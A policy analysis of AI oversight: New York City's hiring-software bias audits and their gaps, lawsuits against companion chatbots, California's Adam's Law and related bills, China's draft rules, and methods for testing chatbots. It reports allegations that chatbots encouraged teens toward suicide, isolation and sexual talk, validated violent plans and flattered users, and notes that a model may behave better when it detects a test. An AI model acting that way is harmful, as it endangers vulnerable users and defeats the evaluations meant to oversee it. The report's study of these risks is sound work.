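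The required audit also leaves out age and disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit by sex and race could have missed this, especially if few older people applied. An age ratio would be easy enough to add, but disability is harder because disabilities vary so much and many applicants would not disclose one. A reviewer might learn more by checking whether a program that rates spoken answers scores someone with a stammer fairly.

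For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but employers seldom interview half of their applicants. If 104 of 200 men and 96 of 200 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, and they are 30 men and 10 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The auditor does not have to report the interview ratio.

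Combining data from several employers can hide even more. For example, two companies might use the same program, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The program selects 40 men and 20 women at the first company, and 20 men and 40 women at the second. Each company has a ratio of 0.50, but together they have selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.00. The rules let either company publish the combined result if it contributed its own data, and the companies don't need to be hiring for similar jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that employment standards already consider the effect on each position, and argues that audits of algorithms should do the same.

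Applicants who read the bias audit reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington are probably seeing some results from the same analyses of tools made by one vendor, HireVue, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

### What employers have published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

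The search missed any notices that employers sent by email, because the students did not apply for jobs. Most of the sample were companies that hire Cornell graduates, and 124 of the employers had no vacancy in the city at the time. The students found 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 that did, which is hardly a better rate. The half-hour limit seems fair, because an audit that a trained student can't find in that time is not much use to an applicant.

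Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer and by November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but some of the other employers may have stopped using the software.

Wright and colleagues counted nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of audits. Both can be right because a single audit may contain more than twenty ratios. In the larger study, all the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

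The published audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones. A ratio of 0.60 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue, so the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many tools, perhaps most, have ratios below four-fifths. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. This reduces one of the risks of publishing, but rejected applicants can still sue.

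Missing information is another problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known applicants from a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

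when all the unknown applicants belong to that group. Suppose the tool selected 54 of 200 women, or 27 percent, against 30 percent of men. The ratio is a respectable 0.90. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 54 out of 300, or 18 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.71.

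In the worst case, 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That case is very unlikely, and the figure falls to 28 percent if the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. The city forbids auditors to guess people's race or sex, which avoids one source of error but leaves the data missing. Auditors could at least report the selection rate for people who did not answer, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If that rate was close to everyone else's, the extreme possibilities would be less worrying.

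The rules allow audits to use "test data" when an employer lacks enough real data, and 16 percent of the reports did so. A few of these audits gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, so their ratios do not measure bias in the hiring software. An applicant who saw only the table would not know this.

### The Comptroller's comparison

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the potential violations concerned the quality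 of the audits, the independence of the auditors, data and methods, and public posting.

Nobody has established that all 17 were violations. But the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain, and DLA Piper reports that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the department was checking some of the employers that had made the most effort. Neither count covers employers that had published none.

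The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, where people are supposed to report violations, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working line would not help much, because applicants who receive no notice have little reason to suspect that software was involved.

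The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and part of another, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations fully. Those refusals leave the main weakness in place. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.)

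### Why a missing audit proves so little

Suppose two banks use the same program to score applicants. The first interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. The second tells its managers to weight the score at 30 percent and experience and education at 35 percent each. Because the score doesn't carry the most weight, the second bank is exempt unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions. A third bank uses no software, and a fourth breaks the law by not publishing a required audit. None of the last three banks would have an audit on its website, so a visitor couldn't tell which one was breaking the law.

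Researchers can count the employers that have complied with the law but not those that have failed to, because they do not know which employers it covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it did not think the law covered the tool.

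The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly consider themselves exempt from the audits if human managers play the predominant part in the decision. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of covered tools so much that most companies thought theirs fell outside it.

An inspector could test an employer's claim by comparing the program's scores with the managers' decisions. If managers interviewed nearly everyone the program ranked highly and almost nobody else, the employer's stated weights would look doubtful. This wouldn't prove the claim false, because a competent manager and a competent program might well prefer the same people. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would cover more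 harmless tools, but an inspector can check whether a program produces a score much more easily than how much a manager relied on it.

### What auditors get to see

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many of the difficulties they describe arise because the vendor has the model but the employer has the duty to get an audit. Auditors had great trouble getting data from either company. The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Most of the auditors felt obliged to address the four-fifths guideline for their clients' sake, even though they thought it was flawed and the law does not mention it.

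Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can do the required calculations from a table of applicants and outcomes without seeing the software. If the employer or vendor prepared that table, the auditor needs the original records to know whether anything is missing, much like the California officials who watched Cruise's video.

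Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that built software to automate the audits. Automation makes the calculation cheaper and more consistent, but it cannot restore the records of applicants who were left out of the data.

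### The case for keeping the law

Wright and colleagues strongly criticize the law but defend part of it. They think it does the most good by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. One company told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the managers who replaced the software may also be biased, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for those managers' decisions.

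The law also created the first public record of its kind. Because employers had to publish audit results, critics learned of the random scores and missing data, and the Comptroller could check the department's work. Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of all 116 audits into an open dataset, so other researchers can compare tools and auditors without repeating hundreds of hours of searching.

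This is a good argument for publishing audits, but a weaker one for the way New York does it. The city has no central collection of audits. Employers sometimes replace an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a proper copy. They suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. This would cost little, and the agency could immediately see whose audit had expired.

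### Changes in 2026

Enforcement may become stricter before the law does. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will become more aggressive under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff than the department had before. That forecast covers all of the department's work, and the department will have to divide its attention between hiring software and everything else it polices. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in employment decisions, affect employees.

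In June 2026 the state legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). If the state asks for enough detail, these reports could show which employers use AI, information that researchers lack. Fisher Phillips describes other state bills that would close the exemption for tools that only assist managers and let applicants sue vendors and developers as well as employers.

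The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) compares the different approaches other states have taken. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notice but no audit. It lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test their software and fix what they find, whereas in New York a published ratio of 0.60 mainly helps the people suing the employer. But Connecticut employers will not have to publish their tests, and researchers there will have no collection of audits to examine.

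## Proposals for reviewing companion chatbots

Several families who have sued the makers of companion chatbots could read the messages the software had sent their child, whereas job applicants seldom find out how hiring software assessed them. As a result, lawyers and judges became the first outsiders with any power over companion chatbots to examine them closely, after the harm had occurred.

### What the lawsuits allege

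In November 2023, thirteen-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. Her family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and held sexual conversations with her. In Florida, fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. A Texas family alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged their autistic teenage son to harm himself and suggested that he would be justified in killing his parents for limiting his screen time.

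The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, lists these cases alongside several involving ChatGPT. The best known is that of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and advised him on methods. In one message from the case, the chatbot told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let people see, but that it was "still here, still listening, still your friend".

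Some of the people in these cases were adults, and some harmed others. In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Court filings allege that ChatGPT validated her violent ideas and helped her plan the attack. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence. It did not alert the police, and she opened another account.

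A complaint gives one side's account, and the committee's analysis sometimes repeats allegations as fact. The conversations are strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence that it caused a death, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair. In the Setzer case, a federal judge rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment barred the claim and let the family proceed on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The ruling did not decide whether the company was at fault, and the parties settled before a jury could.

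The lawsuits still changed the products. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, nearly two years after Juliana Peralta's death. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. A court can force a company to hand over documents and pay damages, which is more than most of the boards in earlier sections could do. But it has to wait until someone is harmed and sues, and a settlement can end the inquiry before anyone establishes what went wrong.

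### The standards board that California dropped

Two months before Adam Raine died, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, which would have created a standards board to oversee AI systems that children use. According to her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025), developers would have classified their own systems by potential harm, and high-risk systems would have needed evaluation before and after release.

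The bill would have set four levels of risk: prohibited, high, moderate and low. According to *New California bill seeks protections for kids interacting with AI systems*, the prohibited level would have included chatbots that could manipulate a child, create an emotional attachment and simulate companionship. Companion chatbots for children would probably have fit that description.

By April 2025 the bill proposed a board of nine members, with the governor, the Senate and the Assembly each appointing three. ETO AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) reserved one seat for an academic and another for an AI developer or a representative of an AI company. Splitting the appointments would have made it harder for any one politician to control the board. The classification was weaker, because a developer could have avoided the stricter evaluations by rating its own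 chatbot as moderate. One version of the bill therefore also required regular audits by independent third parties.

All of these provisions were gone from the bill by the end of the summer. *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, a fact sheet for the bill, lists the board, audits, risk assessments and product labels among the parts that the legislators behind it removed. Cost was one reason, and industry opposition was another. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, welcomed amendments that made it cheaper and confined it to companion chatbots in its statement *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. In an August 2025 coalition letter, CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill even after earlier amendments, citing vague definitions and unclear burdens.

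The final text of the bill kept a prohibition but no longer provided for a reviewer. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), it would have barred anyone from making a companion chatbot available to children if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

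His reading was reasonable, because a persistent user can get a language model to produce almost any text. A careful lawyer might therefore never advise a company that its chatbot was incapable of these things. The original board could have defined the phrase in a way companies could comply with, for example as a maximum failure rate on a standard set of tests. The legislature removed the board to save money, which made the remaining rule harder to comply with.

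### Adam's Law and the shrinking audit

The next proposal for audits was a ballot measure, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which OpenAI and Common Sense Media put forward in January 2026. It covered age checks, risk assessments and independent audits, which OpenAI itself would have had to undergo. Child safety and civil society groups objected to a company writing its own regulations, and one of them, Children Now, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes". The sponsors halted it, and legislators built on its framework in a bill, SB 1119. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026.

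Most of the law's requirements begin in July 2027. A company that lets children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. It must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and offering flattery out of proportion to the context. Unless a parent changes the settings, memory of past conversations and push notifications stay off, and a child can use the company's companion chatbots for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots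 too.

The law also requires independent audits, which California had failed several times to enact. But the audit requirement became narrower as the bill advanced. The committee's July analysis describes the 25 June version, which differs considerably from the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Bill in June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules | First audit by January 2029, then every two years |
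| Rules for audits | The attorney general writes them | No such duty for the attorney general |
| Full report | Always goes to the attorney general | Goes to the attorney general on request, for cause |
| What the public can read | A yearly report by the attorney general | The company's high-level summary |
| Outside researchers | Can apply for anonymized audit data | No access |

The successive summaries that CalMatters (2026) collected show that two more provisions were left out of the law. A later draft would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have allowed families to seek punitive damages.

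Some changes went the other way. The June version required a risk assessment every year, but the final law requires one before each release, which is more useful for a product that changes every few weeks. A company that launches a companion chatbot after January 2029 must have it audited first. A company must also commission an audit before substantially modifying a chatbot if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The audit requirement for modifications therefore depends on the company judging the risk correctly, which OpenAI failed to do with its sycophantic update of April 2025.

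The auditor's access matters more than how often audits take place. The company must provide all reasonably necessary documents, but it may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The report has to describe the company's policies, its internal controls and the tests it performed. The law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot or read a sample of children's conversations, though a good auditor would open a few test accounts anyway. An auditor who did neither could certify that a company followed its crisis protocol on paper without finding out how the chatbot answers a suicidal fifteen-year-old.

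The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The law contains two versions of the audit section. One applies if AB 1405, a companion bill on registering AI auditors, takes effect by January 2027, and the other applies if it does not. Only the latter bars financial ties between the company and the auditor, forbids payment based on results, and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury.

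Until 2032, companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits. The exemption saves start-ups a considerable cost, but it probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps, the kind of product at issue in the earliest lawsuits. Exempt companies must still meet the other requirements and face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million, far more than an employer risks under New York's hiring law.

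One provision requires a company to keep relevant records for at least three years, in a form that others can read, if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. This is a modest requirement, but it could be very useful. Someone investigating such a death would at least know that the records exist, whereas California's regulators had to learn about the missing part of Cruise's video from another agency.

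On the same day, Newsom also signed AB 1709, which creates a body closer to AB 1064's board. The law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), mainly restricts addictive social media features for users under 16, but it also sets up an e-Safety Advisory Commission. The governor appoints four of its seven members. Members are unpaid, and whoever appointed them can remove them at any time. The commission is "purely advisory," so it can only suggest rules, whereas AB 1064's board could have written them for companion chatbots. AB 1709 does not mention chatbots, but the commission may study harmful design in any online service that has to check users' ages, which now arguably includes companion chatbots.

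### Recalling a chatbot

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University and visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks lawmakers should treat companion chatbots like drugs and medical devices instead of information technology, with approval before sale and monitoring afterwards. In the institution's *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026), a discussion of her policy brief, she points out that the United States regulates drugs and medical devices carefully but hardly regulates information technology at all.

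Bernstein bases her argument on three layers of harm. The most visible is the lack of safeguards, as when a chatbot encourages suicide. The second is addictive features, some familiar from social media, such as notifications, and some new, such as sycophancy and a simulated human personality. The deepest is the displacement of human relationships. Children learn to get along with people through arguments, embarrassment and heartbreak, which they do not experience with a companion that is always available and always agrees. A child who has not developed these skills may find people harder to deal with and return to the chatbot. She thinks most proposed laws address only the first one or two layers, while bans address all three.

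Millions of people already use companion chatbots, so it is too late to require approval before sale. Bernstein proposes treating bans as recalls, which let a product return once it is safe. On this view, a law that keeps children away from chatbots that simulate a human relationship does not ban chatbots permanently, because a company can remove the dangerous features and put its product back on the market.

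Bernstein's proposal would have been a fair answer to Newsom's veto, but it depends on someone deciding when the product is safe again. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving works like a recall because a regulator will decide when the cars can return. A legislature that passes a ban does not normally review test results afterwards. The proposal therefore needs an agency from the start, even if approval before sale comes later.

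The required evidence also differs by layer. A company could show within weeks that its chatbot no longer encourages self-harm, but showing that it does not stunt children's social development might take a decade. Requiring that proof before the chatbot could return would amount to the permanent ban that Bernstein says she is not proposing. There is also little evidence that chatbots do stunt it. Her comparison of loneliness with smoking fifteen cigarettes a day concerns the effects of loneliness, not whether chatbots cause it. Some users say that companion chatbots help them through illness, stress or isolation alongside their human relationships.

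A recall can itself do harm. Sara Gerke, a health law scholar who took part in the Brookings discussion, said that when companies restrict a chatbot, users' protests resemble withdrawal from an addictive drug. If she is even partly right, a fifteen-year-old who confides in a companion every evening should not lose it overnight. A recall order could stop new sign-ups immediately and require a few weeks' notice for existing users, with information on where else to find support.

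### China's ethics committees and user thresholds

China already requires something like the research ethics board that Miller and colleagues wanted for learning software. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies must set up a science and technology ethics committee if their AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the organization, and researchers may not begin without its approval. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of certain projects, including work on systems that merge human and machine and strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health. It is debatable whether an ordinary companion chatbot belongs in this group.

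In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to carry out a security assessment when they launched such a service, when new technology significantly changed it, and when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They would send the assessment report to the regulator's provincial office. The regulator may have changed these terms in later versions.

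The draft's criteria were more specific than California's in some respects. An assessment had to cover users' ages, how long they used the service, how the provider identified users at high risk, and how it handled complaints. Providers also had to remind users to take a break after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child, and have a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide.

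User numbers are a convenient threshold because a regulator can check them without judging how dangerous a chatbot is, but they are a rough guide to harm. OpenAI's data suggest that roughly 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At the same rate, a service just below 100,000 users would have about 70 such users, and an app designed for emotional attachment might attract more. The draft's assessment at launch would partly cover this gap.

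The provider assesses itself, as in California, but it answers to a regulator that can restrict the service. That regulator also censors political speech, and the same draft required training data to conform to "core socialist values". These rules may make chatbots safer for users in distress. But a government that reviews how chatbots talk to the millions of people who confide in them can use the same power to influence what those people think. This is a good reason to keep a review body's criteria narrow and public.

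### Industry standards, lawsuits and parents

BBB National Programs, an American nonprofit that runs self-regulation programs for businesses, proposes that industry write the rules. Its Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative* invites AI developers, consumer brands, mental health professionals and advocacy groups to discuss the safety of children and teenagers. The risks it lists are reasonable concerns, including sexually explicit roleplay, compulsive use and unhealthy emotional attachment, and it argues that industry cannot wait for lawmakers. But it does not yet set a standard, name a reviewer or describe a penalty.

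The organization has a more substantial record in children's advertising, which its Children's Advertising Review Unit has monitored since 1974. The unit can refer companies that will not cooperate to the Federal Trade Commission. A chatbot scheme could be set up quickly and could cover companies outside California, but it would need a similar threat of referral to a regulator. Otherwise, the companies with the most to hide would not take part.

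*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), model legislation from three consumer and children's groups, would rely on the courts instead. It treats chatbots as products and would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had exercised all reasonable care. This is stricter than negligence law, under which a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. The rule would protect adults as well as children, and nobody would have to decide in advance which designs were safe, since companies would have a financial reason to work that out themselves.

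Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove that the company was careless, but it must still prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is the hardest part of a suicide case. Liability works better for a clear physical failure than for a slow loss of friends, which may never lead to a lawsuit. A small company may also be unable to pay a large judgment.

The bill would require providers each month to assess their chatbots for risks, using metrics chosen by the attorney general or another public authority, and to publish information that the same authority specifies. No independent auditor would check the assessments, so a company could understate its risks. Common metrics would still let outsiders compare companies, which they cannot do under Adam's Law because each company describes its own method. Combining these metrics with California's auditors would be better than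 using either alone.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, objects to much of this. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) writes that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for regulation. But Ambrose argues that legislators, with nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, are copying social media rules that did not work. Ambrose opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users, content restrictions and time limits, arguing that they inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. The paper instead favors parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, more research, and an optional setting on a parent's device that identifies the user to apps as a child.

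The case against time limits is fairly persuasive. Two hours of practising Spanish is different from two hours of confiding in an imaginary boyfriend, but California's default, which a parent can change, treats them alike if the same chatbot provides both. Ambrose's optional setting is similar to the age signal that Adam's Law relies on, although California also requires companies to establish a user's age in other ways when there is no signal.

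Parental controls are a weaker answer to the cases in the lawsuits. They help most when parents already know about the chatbot, but some of these chatbots allegedly told children to keep secrets. Ambrose also warns against scapegoating sycophancy. But the committee's analysis cites a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. A single sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users trusted such systems more. Parents are unlikely to notice these effects through parental controls.

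### What a reviewer would measure

Sexual content is the easiest of the main harms to test. A reviewer can open accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds, steer the conversation towards romance or sex in many ways, and count how often the chatbot complies. By the rule of three, 1,000 varied attempts without a failure would put the failure rate for attempts of that kind below about 0.3 percent. If children made a million such attempts a year, there could still be up to about 3,000 failures. The test also has to imitate children well. A model may behave better than usual if it detects a test, and a real child may approach the subject over several weeks in a way that no script does.

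Responses to suicidal users are harder to grade, because people disagree about what a good answer is. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 had behaved as the company intended in 91 percent of a set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be better. But the clinicians who rated responses in OpenAI's mental health tests agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A difference of a few points between two chatbots may therefore reflect disagreement among raters as much as any difference in how the chatbots behave.

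Long conversations are another gap in testing. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, and Adam Raine had used ChatGPT for months. A good test would therefore run for hundreds of messages, with memory switched on, before the user first hinted at suicide.

A reviewer should also count false alarms. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot in one week, and 1,000 of them are in immediate danger. The company's detector recognizes 90 percent of those, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

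| | In danger | Not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

Although the detector sounds accurate, only about one alert in twelve would be right. If an alert only shows the number of a crisis line, the 9,990 false alerts do little harm. If it notifies parents, some teenagers will stop confiding in anyone, and a few may be in danger at home. Adam's Law lets companies choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line, but it prohibits notification where that risks serious harm to the child. A reviewer would need both error rates to judge whether a company had chosen well. OpenAI faced the same trade-off about notifying police when it banned the Tumbler Ridge account.

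Dependence is the hardest to measure. Hours of use are easy to count, but they do not show whether a child is lonely or enthusiastic. Survey estimates of how common close relationships with chatbots are also differ, partly because the surveys measure different things. The committee cites a report in which about half of teenagers used companion chatbots and 11 percent did so daily. Bernstein cites a survey in which a third of children had a personal relationship with one.

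Reviewers can test for behaviour that is likely to encourage dependence, such as a chatbot pleading with a user not to leave. Finding out whether this makes children lonelier would take a randomized trial that switches off memory or a human persona for some users and follows the children's friendships and moods for several months. The trial would need parents' consent and an ethics board's approval. California's law could also provide evidence. If teenagers' loneliness changes there after July 2027 but not in similar states, the law's new defaults may be part of the reason, though the states will differ in many other ways.

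### Pooling reports from users

These tests all look for problems that somebody has already thought of. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the others. People report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an administrator, who pools the reports over time and acts if a pattern emerges. The administrator could be the company itself, an organization that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government or nonprofit. Relatives can report too, which matters when the user has died or does not see anything wrong.

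Dai and colleagues draw mainly on the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. A single case of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since the condition also occurs without vaccination. When such reports became unusually frequent after Covid-19 vaccinations, officials had reason to investigate a possible link. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they cannot show how one chatbot behaves.

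Informal reporting worked in April 2025, when so many users complained online about ChatGPT's sycophancy that OpenAI noticed. But the problem affected nearly everybody, and the replies made funny screenshots. A chatbot that gives bad advice only to teenagers with eating disorders would attract much less attention.

Pooled reports can reveal a group like that if the administrator compares its share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose 16- and 17-year-olds make up 6 percent of a chatbot's users, and the administrator has received 300 reports that it discouraged someone from seeking help. If every age group reported at the same rate, about 18 of the reports should concern this one:

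300 × 0.06 = 18

If 36 do, chance is a poor explanation. With equal rates, a count that high would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

The threshold has to be strict because the administrator will check many groups repeatedly. Checking 50 groups every week means 2,600 checks a year. If each check had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be about 130 false alarms a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, there would be about one every four years.

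Even a reliable difference in reports may not be a difference in harm. For any group,

reports per user = rate of harm × share of harmed people who report it

In the example, 16- and 17-year-olds report a little more than twice as often as everyone else. They may suffer twice as much harm or be twice as willing to complain. Underreporting is more worrying. A child who is ashamed, or who regards the chatbot as a friend, may never report it, so a group with few reports is not necessarily safe. Someone could also organize a campaign of false reports, as users once organized against Tay. Reviewers should therefore investigate a pattern of reports, using test accounts and a sample of conversations, before it leads to a recall.

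Adam's Law provides some of what this comparison needs. Companies must let outsiders report incidents to them, and by January 2028 the attorney general must open a channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. The law does not require the attorney general to pool the complaints, look for groups with unusual complaint rates or publish the results. Calculating those rates also requires the number of users in each group, which only the company knows. The new age signals will sort many users into four age brackets, so the attorney general could ask companies for the number of users in each bracket without collecting names.

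## State-designated private verifiers in California and elsewhere

Companies that must hire an auditor under Adam's Law will need a way to tell competent auditors from firms that merely call themselves AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law. Under SB 813, California will designate qualified reviewers as IVOs. Participation is voluntary, and the original bill would have rewarded companies much more for taking part by protecting them from most lawsuits.

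### The immunity that California dropped

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, describes the March 2025 version of the bill, under which the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, anyone the injured person sued could have used the certificate as a complete defence, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

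The committee imagined a robotaxi company that notices serious faults in its certified software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer for negligence. Parents whose child died after a certified chatbot encouraged suicide would have been in much the same position. The committee also thought companies would avoid looking for dangers in certified products, because knowing of a danger might make them seem to have caused the harm intentionally. In that respect, the bill could have been worse for safety than having no certificates.

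The bill also provided weak supervision of the certifiers. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier, could not have changed its plan, and would have relied on the certifier to audit its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supported the original bill in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. It argued that liability protection would reward companies for taking precautions early and give them predictable rules without heavy regulation. It also warned against letting private certifiers gain coercive powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, for expelling a firm without adequate government oversight.

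A voluntary scheme needs some reward, or only the most careful companies will join. But the immunity this bill originally offered would have taken away injured people's claims. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. A court could set the presumption aside once it saw evidence to the contrary. Since people who sue for negligence normally have to produce such evidence anyway, the presumption would have been worth much less to companies than immunity.

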